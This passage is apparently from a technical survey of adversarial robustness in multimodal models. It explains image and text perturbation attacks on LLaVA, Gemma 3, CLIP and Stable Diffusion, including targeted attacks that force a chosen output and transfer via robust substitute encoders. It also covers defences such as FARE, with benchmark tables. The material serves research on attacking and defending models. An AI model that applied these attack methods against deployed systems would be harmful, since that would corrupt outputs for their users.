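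Attackers without access to the encoder must rely on perturbations that transfer, and these work less often. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports a success rate of 19.3% for untargeted attacks on COCO captions, slightly higher than that of X-Transfer, an earlier method.

### GRILL on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5

Ramanaik and colleagues also tried GRILL, their method for strengthening weak gradients, on two vision-language models. They treated the logits as the output and the hidden states of the vision and language parts as the latent codes. Both models have many ill-conditioned layers, like the autoencoders on which GRILL helped most.

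For Gemma 3, Ramanaik and colleagues compared the answers to 300 clean and altered images using BERT precision and recall. These scores match the words of two answers by meaning, using vectors from the language model BERT. Precision measures how much of the new answer agrees with the clean one, and recall measures how much of the clean answer is preserved in the new one. GRILL produced lower scores than five other attacks. For Qwen 2.5, they gave only examples of altered answers, because a full evaluation would have taken too much computation.

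In the examples, GRILL did more damage than the other attacks only at very small budgets. At larger budgets, the other attacks did comparable damage, so GRILL mainly shows that these models can fail under smaller perturbations than the other attacks would suggest.

The paper gives inconsistent perturbation budgets for the two models, but its description of the experiments lists 0.0005 to 0.0009 for Gemma 3. On a 0 to 1 scale, that is less than a quarter of one level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered picture as an 8-bit file would round the perturbation away. These results are therefore better evidence about the network's sensitivity than about pictures an attacker could post online.

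### FARE

Since an attack on the encoder alone can ruin the answer, a more robust encoder might protect the whole model. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a defence called FARE, which fine-tunes the image encoder and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If $\phi_0$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one, the objective is

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta) - \phi_0(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

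The inner problem is an untargeted latent-space attack that looks for the point in the ball whose code is furthest from the original encoder's code for the clean image. When fine-tuning begins, $\phi$ equals $\phi_0$, so the objective is exactly the earlier formula with squared Euclidean distance. The reference code stays fixed as the new encoder changes.

The smooth encoders of 2020 could reduce their penalty by shrinking all their codes. FARE's fixed reference prevents this, because shrinking the codes would move them away from the reference and raise the loss.

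The fixed reference also lets the language model keep working without retraining. If $L$ is the largest squared distance between the new code of any image in the ball and the original code of the clean image, then the clean image's new code is within $\sqrt{L}$ of its original one, because the ball includes the clean image. By the triangle inequality, the new codes of any two images in the ball are within $2\sqrt{L}$ of each other. These bounds would be a certificate for the code if $L$ were known exactly, but FARE only estimates it with ten steps of PGD.

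FARE needs no labels, and its fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. On LLaVA-1.5, the table compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier defence that fine-tunes the encoder to classify perturbed images correctly. VQAv2 is a set of questions about images, scored by percentage accuracy.

| Encoder | COCO, no attack | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, no attack | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
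| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE loses less quality on clean images than TeCoA does. One reason is that TeCoA trains with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a code, while the language model receives the code at its full length.

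Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 targeted attempts to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, using a perturbation budget of 4/255. All of them succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. But untargeted attacks at the same budget still cut the COCO score of LLaVA with the FARE encoder by 60%.

Testing only with transferred attacks would also have made the FARE model look more robust than it is. When the researchers computed perturbations on LLaVA with the original encoder and applied them to the FARE version, its captions still scored 105.3. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations computed on a FARE encoder did transfer well. With a budget of 16/255, they reduced MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, whereas perturbations computed on the original CLIP encoder reduced it only to 55.2. Publishing a robust encoder can therefore give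 attackers a better substitute model.

Mei and colleagues also say that FARE's training attack acts on the class token. If so, FARE only indirectly protects the patch vectors that LLaVA uses.

### Stronger tests and defences from 2026

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested robust encoders at a budget of 8/255. They retrained FARE at 4/255 for higher-resolution images and averaged LLaVA's CIDEr scores over COCO and Flickr30k. An attack using one correct caption per image reduced the average from 87.56 to 38.98. A stronger attack, which used several captions and gave the most resistant images a second, more precise round, reduced it to 13.03.

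Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the codes close to CLIP's limits how robust an encoder can become. They replaced LLaVA's encoder with one adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions, then trained the other parts of LLaVA to use the new encoder's codes. This model averaged 96.1 without an attack and 41.57 under the stronger attack.

This comparison changes both the training data and the constraint on the codes, so it can't separate their effects. Dropping the constraint alone is probably not enough. An unconstrained encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet, whose images have labels instead of captions, scored 7.26 under the stronger attack, lower than FARE, but it was also a smaller network.

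They then tried adversarial training on the rest of LLaVA, using captions and answers as the reference. With the standard CLIP encoder, this cut the clean average from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model scored zero under the stronger attack. With the robust encoder, it raised the attacked caption score from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%, but slightly reduced performance on clean images. When they also updated the encoder, the attacked caption score fell to 35.1.

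A defence that takes less compute is to add random noise to each image before the model processes it. This raised the standard model's scores from near zero to about those of the robust models, even when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies. But Malik and colleagues report that the improvement does not extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks.

### When the input is text

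A language model represents each input token as a vector, but a small change to that vector usually produces one that matches no token. Researchers therefore limit changes to text by counting edits or by measuring the distance between the encodings of the original and altered sentences.

The Levenshtein distance counts how many characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. A limit on this distance gives a discrete version of the ball. With an alphabet of 96 symbols, a 60-character sentence has about 11,500 texts within one edit and tens of millions within two. An attacker can't move continuously between these texts, so they have to run the model on each candidate or use gradients to guess which ones are worth trying.

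Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used gradients to attack translation systems. If $w$ is the vector of a word in the sentence and $w'$ is the vector of a possible replacement, the estimated effect on the attacker's objective is

$$(w' - w)^\top \nabla_w L$$

The attack picks the position and word with the highest estimate. The estimate uses the same linear approximation that works for small image perturbations, but it may be poor when the two word vectors are far apart.

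An edit can also change the correct answer. Replacing "he's very adversarial" with "he's very friendly" changes only one word, but a good translator should translate the two sentences differently.

Michel and colleagues proposed that a successful attack must damage the meaning of the translation more than it damages the meaning of the original sentence. Let $s$ be the similarity between the original and altered sentences, from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the relative drop in the translation's similarity to a correct translation. The attack succeeds if $s + d > 1$. The table applies this test to average results for one French-to-English system, with similarity measured by overlapping strings of characters.

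| Allowed replacements | $s$ | $d$ | $s + d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.979 |
| One of the 10 words with the nearest vectors | 0.765 | 0.186 | 0.952 |
| The same word with characters swapped | 0.880 | 0.179 | 1.058 |

The unrestricted attack damaged the translations most, but on average it damaged the original sentences slightly more than the translations. Only the misspellings passed the test. Substituting words with nearby vectors didn't reliably preserve the meaning either. In one case, it replaced the French for "why" with a word for "interrogate".

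Distances between whole sentences can also miss changes that any reader would notice. In an attack on a system that classifies film reviews, Henderson and colleagues added the words "fiorentino brio" to "a benign but forgettable sci fi diversion". The distance between the two versions, measured with a sentence encoder, was 0.0.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE to CLIP's text encoder by replacing the norm ball with a limit of $k$ character edits:

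$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\mathrm{Lev}(S_i,\, S') \le k} \big\|f_\theta(S') - f_0(S_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $S_i$ is the original text, $S'$ is the altered text, and $f_0$ and $f_\theta$ are the original and new encoders. The search tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there. It took about 3 seconds for 128 sentences, while a more thorough search took 118 seconds, and training with either gave almost the same robustness.

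They also banned edits that create a new English word. Without this rule, training would push the encoder to give "a cat" and "a car" the same code. Training without it also reduced CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 74.7% to 65.5%, because CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its code with the codes of written labels. With the rule, accuracy on clean pictures was 72.6%, and accuracy at sorting news articles by topic under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%.

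The same kind of attack can work on image generators that take a written prompt. Abad Rocamora and colleagues changed two characters in each prompt to make its encoding as different as possible from the original's. In two of five examples, Stable Diffusion XL then produced a completely different picture.

They trained the image and text encoders separately and did not test attacks on both inputs at once. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines image and text attacks, limiting the ℓ∞ norm of the image perturbation and the number of replaced words.
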